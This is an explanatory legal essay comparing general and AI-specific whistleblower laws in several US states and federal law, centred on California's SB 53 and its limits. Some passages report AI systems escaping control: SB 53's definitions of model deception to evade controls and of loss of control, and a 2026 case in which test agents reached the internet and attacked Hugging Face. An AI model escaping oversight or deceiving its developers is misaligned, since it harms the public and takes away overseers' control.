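# Whistleblower protection for AI workers: a law of their own or one law for every industry?

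## What protection does general employment law give a worker at an AI company?

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against workers who report wrongdoing or danger at the organization they work for. Retaliation means firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report. In the United States these laws take two main forms. A general whistleblower law protects workers in all or nearly all industries. A sector-specific whistleblower law, such as the federal statute for railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions, protects only workers in one industry or only reports about one kind of activity.

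Employees at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test new models before release, so they may learn of a dangerous capability before anyone outside does. To help them report it safely, a legislature can write a law for the AI industry, as California did in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), or it can rely on general law and improve it where it falls short. How much an AI-specific law adds depends on what general law already covers, which in the United States varies a great deal from state to state.

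### At-will employment and its exceptions

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can fire them at any time, for any reason or none, according to Workplace Fairness' *Filing a Whistleblower or Retaliation Claim*. Over the past half-century, courts and legislatures have created some exceptions.

For whistleblowers, the main court-made exception is a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. The worker argues that the firing undermines a policy so important to the public that a court should not let it stand, even if no statute gives the worker a right to sue. Illinois judges developed their version in a line of cases that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Illinois Whistleblower Law* lists, starting with Kelsay v. Motorola (1978). In Palmateer v. International Harvester (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man fired after he gave police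 information about a coworker's suspected crime. California also recognizes the claim, and CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, says that firing an employee for reporting violations of law would probably be wrongful there even without a whistleblower statute.

The difficulty for an AI worker is identifying a public policy that the firing violated. California courts require the policy to be based on a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In Green v. Ralee Engineering (1998), an inspector at an aircraft-parts maker said the company had fired him for objecting to the shipment of defective parts. The California Supreme Court let his suit proceed because the policy he relied on was found in federal aviation safety regulations. A worker who objects to the release of an AI model may find no comparable regulation to cite.

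### What a whistleblower statute has to settle

Statutes give workers more certainty than public-policy claims do, because the legislature decides in advance which workers the law protects, what they may report and to whom, how sure they must be, and what they can recover if their employer retaliates.

Lawyers call the set of people a law protects its personal scope. Disputes over it usually concern independent contractors, who work for a company without being its employees. This matters in AI because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

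Material scope is what the law protects a worker for reporting. A violation-of-law standard protects only reports of conduct the worker believes is illegal. A substantial and specific danger standard also protects reports of serious dangers to health or safety, even when no law has been broken. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) cite the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, as a model for the wording of the danger standard.

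A statute must also name who may receive a report, such as a supervisor or a government agency. A worker who goes to anyone else, such as a journalist, risks losing protection. Most statutes require a reasonable belief, meaning that the worker had sensible grounds for the report, even if it proves mistaken. Some require only good faith, which is usually easier to show because it depends more on honesty than on the quality of the evidence. A report that meets all these conditions is a protected disclosure. If the employer retaliates anyway, the worker may receive money, the old job back, or both.

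### California

California's general statute matters most in practice because many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) covers employees across industries and uses the violation-of-law standard, under which the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. It protects disclosures to government and law enforcement agencies, anyone with authority over the employee, and coworkers with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

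Several of the statute's provisions particularly help safety staff. It applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job. It forbids employers to retaliate because they believe that an employee "may disclose" information, so it also protects someone fired to prevent a report. It bars workplace policies that would prevent employees from reporting. However, it lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. A report about an unreleased model could easily contain trade secrets, and an employee who hands over internal test results can expect the employer to argue that this exception applies.

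California also makes retaliation comparatively easy to prove, under a companion provision, section 1102.6. The California Supreme Court interpreted it in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG Architectural Finishes in Lowe's stores. Lawson said a supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers had not requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would avoid buying it back. He complained to PPG's ethics hotline, and months later the company fired him, citing poor performance. A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that the stated reason was a pretext, a false reason that hid the real one.

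Kruger (2022), writing for a unanimous court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, said this was the wrong test. Under section 1102.6, the employee must show only by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that whistleblowing was a "contributing factor" in the decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee with a mixed record can therefore win. Employers can usually find some fault with a worker they want to dismiss, so this rule may matter as much as the list of protected subjects.

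An employee who wins can recover damages and attorney's fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Institute for Law & AI calls the penalty meager for companies with revenue above half a billion dollars, but adds that a suit for damages could deter them more. The burden of proof and the remedies matter only if the worker's report qualifies. Section 1102.5 does not cover an employee who warns of a serious danger to the public but has no reason to think that anyone is breaking a law.

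### New York and Illinois

New York's general statute, section 740 of its Labor Law (*Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), protects a worker who reasonably believes that an activity, policy or practice of the employer breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." It covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors, and it protects people who object to the activity or refuse to take part in it.

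The law has been this broad only since January 2022. Before then, a worker was generally protected only if there was an actual violation of law that also endangered the public, as the text in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* shows. A worker could lose the case for being honestly mistaken about the law or for reporting a danger that was lawful. The standard is now reasonable belief, but disputes about what workers believed continue. In *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a case in the New York courts, the employer sought dismissal, arguing that the plaintiff could not establish a reasonable belief in any violation.

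New York, unlike California, requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem before going to a public body. The statute waives this step in five situations, two of which are relevant to AI. One is an "imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety." The other is when the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it.

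On paper, the remedies are fuller than California's. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, attorney's fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted willfully, maliciously or wantonly. The worker has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. But a judge may order a worker whose case had no basis in law or fact to pay the employer's legal fees.

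Illinois adopted a danger standard more recently, in a bill that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in August 2024 and that changed the state's general law from January 2025. Safety+Health's *New Illinois law aimed at protecting workers from retaliation* reports that the changes extended protection to workers who report violations or dangers directly to their employer, and added blacklisting to the definition of retaliation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's amended *Whistleblower Act*, an employee needs only a "good faith belief" that an activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee may report to a government agency without telling the employer first.

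Illinois's law is narrower than New York's in two respects. Its definition of "employee" excludes people who are genuinely in business for themselves, so an outside red-teamer might not qualify. Its section on refusing to participate protects only workers who believe that taking part would break the law. The law therefore protects an engineer for reporting a lawful but dangerous release, but not, under that section, for refusing to work on it.

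Enforcement is stronger. The employee can sue for reinstatement, back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages (without having to prove a loss), a further $10,000 civil penalty, and legal costs. The state attorney general can also investigate and bring a case, which helps workers who cannot afford to sue. A violation is also a misdemeanor, so the employer may face criminal liability.

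### Texas and federal law

Some states have no general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. The Texas Whistleblower Act, for instance, covers only public employees. The Texas Supreme Court has made one narrow exception to at-will employment, in Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck (1985), for workers fired solely for refusing to perform an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. In Austin v. HealthTrust (1998), the court declined to create a general claim for private-sector whistleblowers. Texas has separate statutes for some groups, such as nurses, but an engineer or researcher at a software company would usually have to rely on the Sabine Pilot exception.

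Federal law does not fill this gap, because Congress has passed many separate whistleblower statutes for private-sector workers rather than one that covers them all. Work Lawyers, a website on California employment law, contrasts the breadth of section 1102.5 with federal laws that apply only to particular industries or kinds of misconduct. Federal workplace safety law, for example, protects workers who complain about hazards to employees, so it is of little use to someone worried about harm to the public.

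The federal statute an AI worker is most likely to have heard of is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals. It protects employees of publicly traded companies, and of their contractors, who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules. This could help a researcher who believes that a listed company is lying to shareholders about the safety of its products, but not one whose only concern is that the products are dangerous. The act also doesn't cover employees of an AI company with no publicly traded securities, unless that company is a subsidiary of a publicly traded company or is working as a contractor for one.

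### One case under five laws

To see the differences, suppose that a safety researcher employed by an AI company tests a model the company is about to release and concludes that it gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The researcher knows that no law forbids the release but tells the state attorney general anyway, and the company fires the researcher for doing so.

Before SB 53, the researcher would probably have had no claim under California's section 1102.5. The attorney general is a proper recipient and the belief is reasonable, but it concerns a danger rather than a violation. In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold wrote that a new California law protecting AI employees who report violations would probably be redundant, but that protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers would add to existing law.

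If the company had publicly promised never to release a model with this capability, the researcher's lawyer might argue that the promise was deceptive and that the researcher had reported a breach of consumer protection law. That argument works only if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe the law was being violated when making the report, and in this example the researcher had no violation in mind. The lawyer could also bring a public-policy claim. Gantt, a Harvard law student who has written on AI whistleblowing, suggests that a worker fired for disclosing a serious risk might win such a claim. Federal law makes it a crime to develop biological weapons, and a court might infer from that law a public policy against spreading the means to make them. The company would reply that it had released a general-purpose product and did not intend to arm anyone. It is hard to predict which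 side would win, and an employee would have to decide whether to report before finding out.

New York law would probably protect the researcher if the researcher had first told a supervisor and given the company time to respond. If the researcher had gone directly to the attorney general, the case would depend on the exceptions to that requirement. The company would argue that the danger was not "imminent," because someone would still have to obtain materials and build a weapon after the release. The researcher might do better with the exception for a supervisor who already knows and will not act. Test results normally go to managers, and a decision to release the model despite those results would be good evidence that the managers knew of the danger and would not act.

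The danger must also be "specific," in Illinois as well, and it is uncertain whether this one qualifies. The company could argue that the harm depends on what an unknown criminal might do at some unknown time. The researcher would answer that the report named a particular model and capability and a planned release date. The researcher's argument seems better, since "specific" most naturally excludes vague fears about AI in general. Still, the statutes do not define the phrase, and neither legislature wrote it with probabilistic risks from software in mind.

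Illinois gives the researcher the strongest protection of the five. A good-faith belief is enough, and the researcher can report to the attorney general without warning the employer first. The attorney general could also sue the company for retaliating.

In Texas the researcher would almost certainly lose. The state's whistleblower statute does not apply to private employees, and the researcher did not refuse to commit a crime. Sarbanes-Oxley would not help either, because the report did not concern fraud and went to a state official. The act protects reports to federal agencies, members of Congress and supervisors.

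| Law | Does it protect reports of a danger that breaks no law? | Is the state attorney general a permitted recipient? | Likely result for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 (before SB 53) | No | Yes | No claim under the statute; an uncertain public-policy claim |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | Protection, if the researcher told a supervisor or an exception applies |
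| Illinois Whistleblower Act (from 2025) | Yes | Yes | Protection |
| Texas court-made law | No | No protection for reports | No claim |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | No | No | No claim |

Small changes in the facts would alter these results. New York would still protect the researcher if they were an independent contractor, but Illinois probably would not. If the release broke a law, or the researcher reasonably but wrongly believed that it did, California's section 1102.5 would apply, with a burden of proof that favors the researcher. A California employee therefore has strong protection or almost none, depending on a legal question that a scientist may be poorly equipped to answer.

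### Suits by AI and robotics workers

Two recent California lawsuits show how workers use general law. In both, the company fired the worker in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so neither worker can rely on its protections.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots, sued the company for wrongful termination in federal court in the Northern District of California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), the complaint accuses the company of dismissing several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull." His lawyers say the company fired him days after his "most direct and documented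 safety complaints" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025; Newsio, 2025). No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the claims remain allegations.

A robotics engineer can often tie a safety complaint to existing law, because the people near a dangerous robot include the company's own staff. A whistleblower rights notice from CSUDH, a California state university, lists unsafe working conditions among the things an employee may report.

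The second suit is closer to the example of the fired researcher. Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and later led work on research tools for its chatbot, Grok. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in the Superior Court for Santa Clara County (BAM Law, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*). Kim claims that trying to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for the company's leadership (Reuters, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026). The complaint describes repeated warnings, including one that the chatbot could spread discrimination or weapons-related information (eWeek, *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims*, 2026). He says xAI fired him before a planned presentation to its leadership about safety (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says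 He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

Section 1102.5 covers reports to supervisors and firings meant to prevent a report, so a claim would not fail because Kim gave the warnings internally or because of the timing. The subject of the warnings is a bigger obstacle. Discrimination is often illegal, so a complaint about it may well describe a violation. For the warning about weapons, Kim would need to show reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking an existing law, no matter how serious the danger was.

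## What did California's AI law add to its general whistleblower law?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, two weeks after xAI fired Kim. Most of the act deals with what AI companies must publish about the risks of their models. A short chapter at the end, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, protects whistleblowers. It lets some workers report a danger without showing that anyone broke a law, a requirement that poses a problem for Kim's warning about weapons. The chapter covers only certain workers and certain dangers, so much still depends on the general statute, section 1102.5.

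### Which workers and which dangers

The chapter applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects their covered employees. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

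Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death, injury or property loss results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

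This list determines which employees are covered but does not limit what they may report, a point some of the law's critics have missed.

It is unclear how many people the definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

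A covered employee may report activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety." New York and Illinois use nearly the same words, but SB 53 adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people," or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

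The act excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

### Where a report can go

Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority." The term means California's attorney general, because the act elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report to the California Legislature each year on covered employees' disclosures.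 It remains unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

Section 1102.5 already forbids rules and policies that stop employees from reporting violations. SB 53 extends the ban to contracts, so a frontier developer may not enter into one that prevents a covered employee from making a report that either law protects. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that employees stood to lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticize it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 still allows a company to ask employees not to criticize it in public, but the company cannot ask covered employees to keep a catastrophic risk from the attorney general.

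Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates' revenue, must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report. A manager therefore cannot easily keep a warning from the board.

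The Institute for Law & AI finds some weaknesses in this channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, but needs reasonable cause for a retaliation claim. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity, and have no protection under SB 53. Anonymity may also be fragile, because if a company opens the channel only to covered employees, few people could have written a given report. Since the act requires only a "reasonable" process, a company could have its own lawyers run it.

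### What an employee can win

SB 53 uses the same burden of proof that helped Wallen Lawson, the paint salesman, under the general law. A judge can also issue an injunction to restrain the company while the case continues. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would discourage other covered employees from coming forward, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. These rules add little that is new. The institute notes that employees who report violations under the general law already have the same help, which SB 53 extends to those who report danger.

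Lawyers disagree about whether whistleblowers can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. Luskin observes that the act does not spell out back pay or damages and predicts litigation over what employees can recover. The Institute for Law & AI expects whistleblowers to be entitled to damages. The disagreement arises because the new chapter mentions only injunctions and legal fees but makes its remedies cumulative with those available under other state laws.

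An employee who reported a violation could therefore claim damages under section 1102.5, but one who reported only a danger would need another claim, most likely wrongful termination in violation of public policy. SB 53 now gives AI workers a statute to base that claim on. A court would probably accept it, but an employee deciding whether to speak up can't be sure.

### Reporting that a company broke SB 53

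SB 53 also indirectly helps employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee." Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 created new legal requirements for AI companies. The act expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations of those requirements under Section 1102.5.

California's AI law created new duties for developers. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses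 and reduces catastrophic risks.

The last of these duties matters most to a whistleblower. AI companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but an employee who saw a company ignore its own framework had no obvious law to cite. Now, if a large frontier developer promises to run a safety test before release and skips it, the company has broken state law, and an engineer, accountant or recruiter with reasonable cause to believe so can report it.

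Covered employees can warn the state that a model is dangerous even if the company has followed every rule. Other employees can report the company only for breaking a rule, though that rule may concern the same danger.

### The fired researcher under SB 53

The safety researcher in the earlier example found that an unreleased model gave expert-level help in making a biological weapon, told the state attorney general although no law forbade the release, and lost the job. SB 53 probably protects the researcher if the company is a frontier developer. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is part of assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, biological weapons are on the law's list, and an attack could easily injure more than 50 people. The company's best defense might be that a user could find the same information elsewhere.

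Small changes to the facts produce quite different results.

Suppose the researcher works on an unrelated product, such as transcription software, and happens to see the test results. The danger is the same and the evidence may be as good, but this researcher is probably not a covered employee and so has no protection for reporting the danger. Section 1102.5 may still protect the researcher if they have reasonable cause to believe that the release breaches the company's framework or that the company's public statements about the model's risks are false. It would therefore help to read the framework before writing to the attorney general.

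If the researcher is a contractor, neither law protects them, whether they report a danger or a violation of SB 53, because both laws cover only employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees. An outside firm that evaluates models for several developers could hardly make that argument.

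Now suppose the researcher is a covered employee but expects the model to cause 40 serious injuries. If 40 is the most that could happen, the harm falls short of the threshold, and the report has no protection unless property damage could exceed $1 billion or the company has also broken a law. But 40 might be an average. A one-in-five chance of 200 injuries, with no injuries otherwise, also averages 40, and the researcher could reasonably call that a material risk of harming more than 50 people. Protection therefore depends on the worst plausible outcomes as well as the average. Because the harm must come from a single incident, ten separate attacks that injured 40 people each would not add up to a catastrophic risk.

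In the last variation, the researcher fears that a criminal will use the model to attack hospital computer systems. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," so a report about an attack that a human directs has no protection as a report of danger, however many patients might die. Oddly, the act treats weapons differently. A model that helps a human make a biological weapon can pose a catastrophic risk even though the human is in charge. The act also does not define "meaningful," so it is unclear whether it covers an attack in which a human chooses the target and leaves AI agents to carry it out over several days.

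### How the text narrowed

SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had proposed broader protection in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm. Newsom then asked a group of AI experts for recommendations, and in their June 2025 report they also favored protecting contractors and third parties.

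By then SB 53 was already before the legislature, and a February amendment had added its whistleblower chapter (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB53*, 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzed the March version and recorded no timely opposition. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the duties to publish safety information. The most important cuts to the whistleblower chapter came between September 2 and September 5, days before the final votes.

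| | SB 53 in March 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | All employees of a developer | Covered employees |
| Which developers | Those that used at least $100 million of computing power to train a model | Those using more than 10^26 operations |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those without meaningful human supervision |
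| Violations named in the chapter | False or misleading statements about managing critical risks | Any breach of the act's transparency duties |
| Who must provide an anonymous internal channel | All developers under the bill | Only large frontier developers |

Some changes broadened the law by halving the casualty threshold and adding to the list of reportable violations. Others narrowed it, mostly by protecting fewer people. The Public Press reports that the bill at one stage covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but that the September amendments removed them along with most ordinary employees.

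It is hard to establish who asked for this. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with his office. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance." Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the clearest explanation, saying that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

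### Criticism and replies

Many critics object to the small number of protected workers. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the change threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Gandhi replied that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and that the sponsors wanted to protect the public without exposing trade secrets.

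The point about trade secrets is weak. SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to government authorities, exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and requires the attorney general to weigh trade secrets before passing a report to another agency. Protecting more workers would not have allowed any of them to publish secrets. The worry about unfair use has more merit. If a company dismisses an employee for poor work after that person has made a protected report, it may have to justify the dismissal with clear and convincing evidence, and this burden grows with the number of protected employees. The Institute for Law & AI also sees one advantage in the narrow definition, because safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports.

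The 50-person threshold has drawn similar criticism. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the requirement, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists and does not have to prove a number. But the institute is right that an employee who cannot estimate the harm may keep quiet. It adds that a threshold this high is unprecedented, and that New York's general law can cover a danger to a single person.

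The Public Press went too far in claiming that SB 53 protects workers only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. It based this on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, but that list defines which employees are covered. Those employees can report a danger arising from a "foreseeable and material risk" before it causes any harm. They can also report a breach of the transparency duties that has hurt no one. A fairer criticism is that SB 53 doesn't protect workers who warn about a danger smaller than a catastrophe unless the company has broken a law.

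A company that fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, but retaliating against an employee still carries a fine of at most $10,000. A company might therefore save money by firing the one person who could reveal a breach. A successful claim for damages would make the firing more expensive, especially if the employee's pay included valuable stock, but Luskin notes that SB 53 still permits arbitration agreements, which can keep such claims out of court.

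SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on how the authorities respond to reports. The institute warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make companies change their behavior. An employee could be fully protected for reporting a lawful but catastrophic risk, and the release could still go ahead. The Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that the attorney general must keep the identity of hotline callers confidential during the initial review, so the institute is only partly right to object that outside reports carry no guarantee of confidentiality.

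Wiener has defended the act as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. This protection was new for California's AI companies, but New York's and Illinois's general laws already protected such reports and covered many more workers.

### The first year

The law applies to frontier developers. As of January 26, 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The revenue test includes affiliates, so xAI is now almost certainly a large frontier developer too.

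Other companies' status is less certain. The Public Press describes Anthropic as subject to the law, although the institute did not include it in January. The act creates no official list, and developers often keep secret how much computing they use, so employees may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions facing California. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027.

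The first major test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener says Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Such an amendment would also help whistleblowers, because every employee could report violations of the new duties.

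On November 16 the state sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also states that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted more than 80 to investigators.

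If that is true, an employee who knew about the undisclosed incidents could have reported a suspected deceptive practice under section 1102.5, whether or not they worked on safety. The general law seems to have been simpler to use here than SB 53's danger provision, which would have required a covered employee to argue that the escapes pointed to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

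Kim's case against xAI shows where SB 53 is simpler than the general law. Kim relies on section 1102.5 and a public-policy claim, so his lawyers have to connect his warnings about bioweapons to existing law. They cite a federal statute on distributing information about weapons, a passage in California's Government Code on guarding against bioterrorism and other AI risks, and consumer protection law. The federal statute is hard to apply because it concerns people who distribute such information knowing that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime.

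If SB 53 had been in force, Kim could have argued simply that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. The complaint says he moved full time to the safety team in July 2025 and helped collect data on risks such as bioweapons, which would very likely make him a covered employee from then on. It would be harder to show that he was covered when he gave his warnings in January 2025, when he led research tools. His complaints about racial bias in Grok would still depend on the general law.

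No retaliation suit under SB 53 itself appears to be public as of early December 2026. The number of covered employees who have reported to the state is unknown. The attorney general must publish the first anonymized summary of their reports in January 2027.

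## Why might AI workers need whistleblower rules of their own?

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that whistleblower law works best when legislators design it around the ways a particular industry keeps its insiders quiet. Its model is finance, where Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to act sooner on AI, before the damage is done. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

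Supporters of AI-specific rules make five main claims: many serious AI dangers are legal, AI workers can lose a lot of money by speaking up, non-employees do much of the safety work, only insiders see unreleased models, and the possible harm is large, fast and hard to reverse. All five could be true without justifying a separate statute, because workers in chemicals, biotechnology, aviation or finance may face the same problems, and a better general law might solve them for everyone.

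### Many of the dangers are legal

The best-known version of this argument comes from AI workers themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Those risks ranged from misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

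The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they have already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has relevant expertise.
- It will let employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
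- It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle goes furthest. The signatories agreed that employees should start with an anonymous process if an adequate one exists, but they wanted to remain free to go to the public until one does. California, New York and Illinois do not clearly protect employees who go to the public.

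Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group gave few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence of danger, but it matters less to the legal argument, which depends on what the law covers. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, which fits their claim to fear retaliation but does not show that the company would have punished them.

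More than two years later, the legal gap remains. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. If no law requires a company to disclose such behavior, an employee can't report its silence as a breach of a duty to disclose.

Other industries differ from AI mainly in how much regulation they already have. Aviation rules cover so much that an engineer who notices a danger can often point to a breach, as the inspector in Green v. Ralee Engineering did. New chemicals and engineered organisms can pose dangers that no rule covers yet, much as AI models do. AI is an extreme case, but it should become less so as legislatures regulate it. SB 53 already makes it a violation to break some safety promises.

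The obvious remedy is to protect workers who report serious dangers, even if the dangers break no law. New York and Illinois do this for workers in every industry. An AI statute could clarify the standard by stating that a risk from a model counts even if the harm would require a criminal to misuse the model. But a statute written for AI can be too narrow. Gantt gives the example of an employee who revealed that some models can induce emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That would probably not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, though it could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health. On this point, the case for a broader rule is stronger than the case for a separate AI law.

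### Speaking up can cost a fortune

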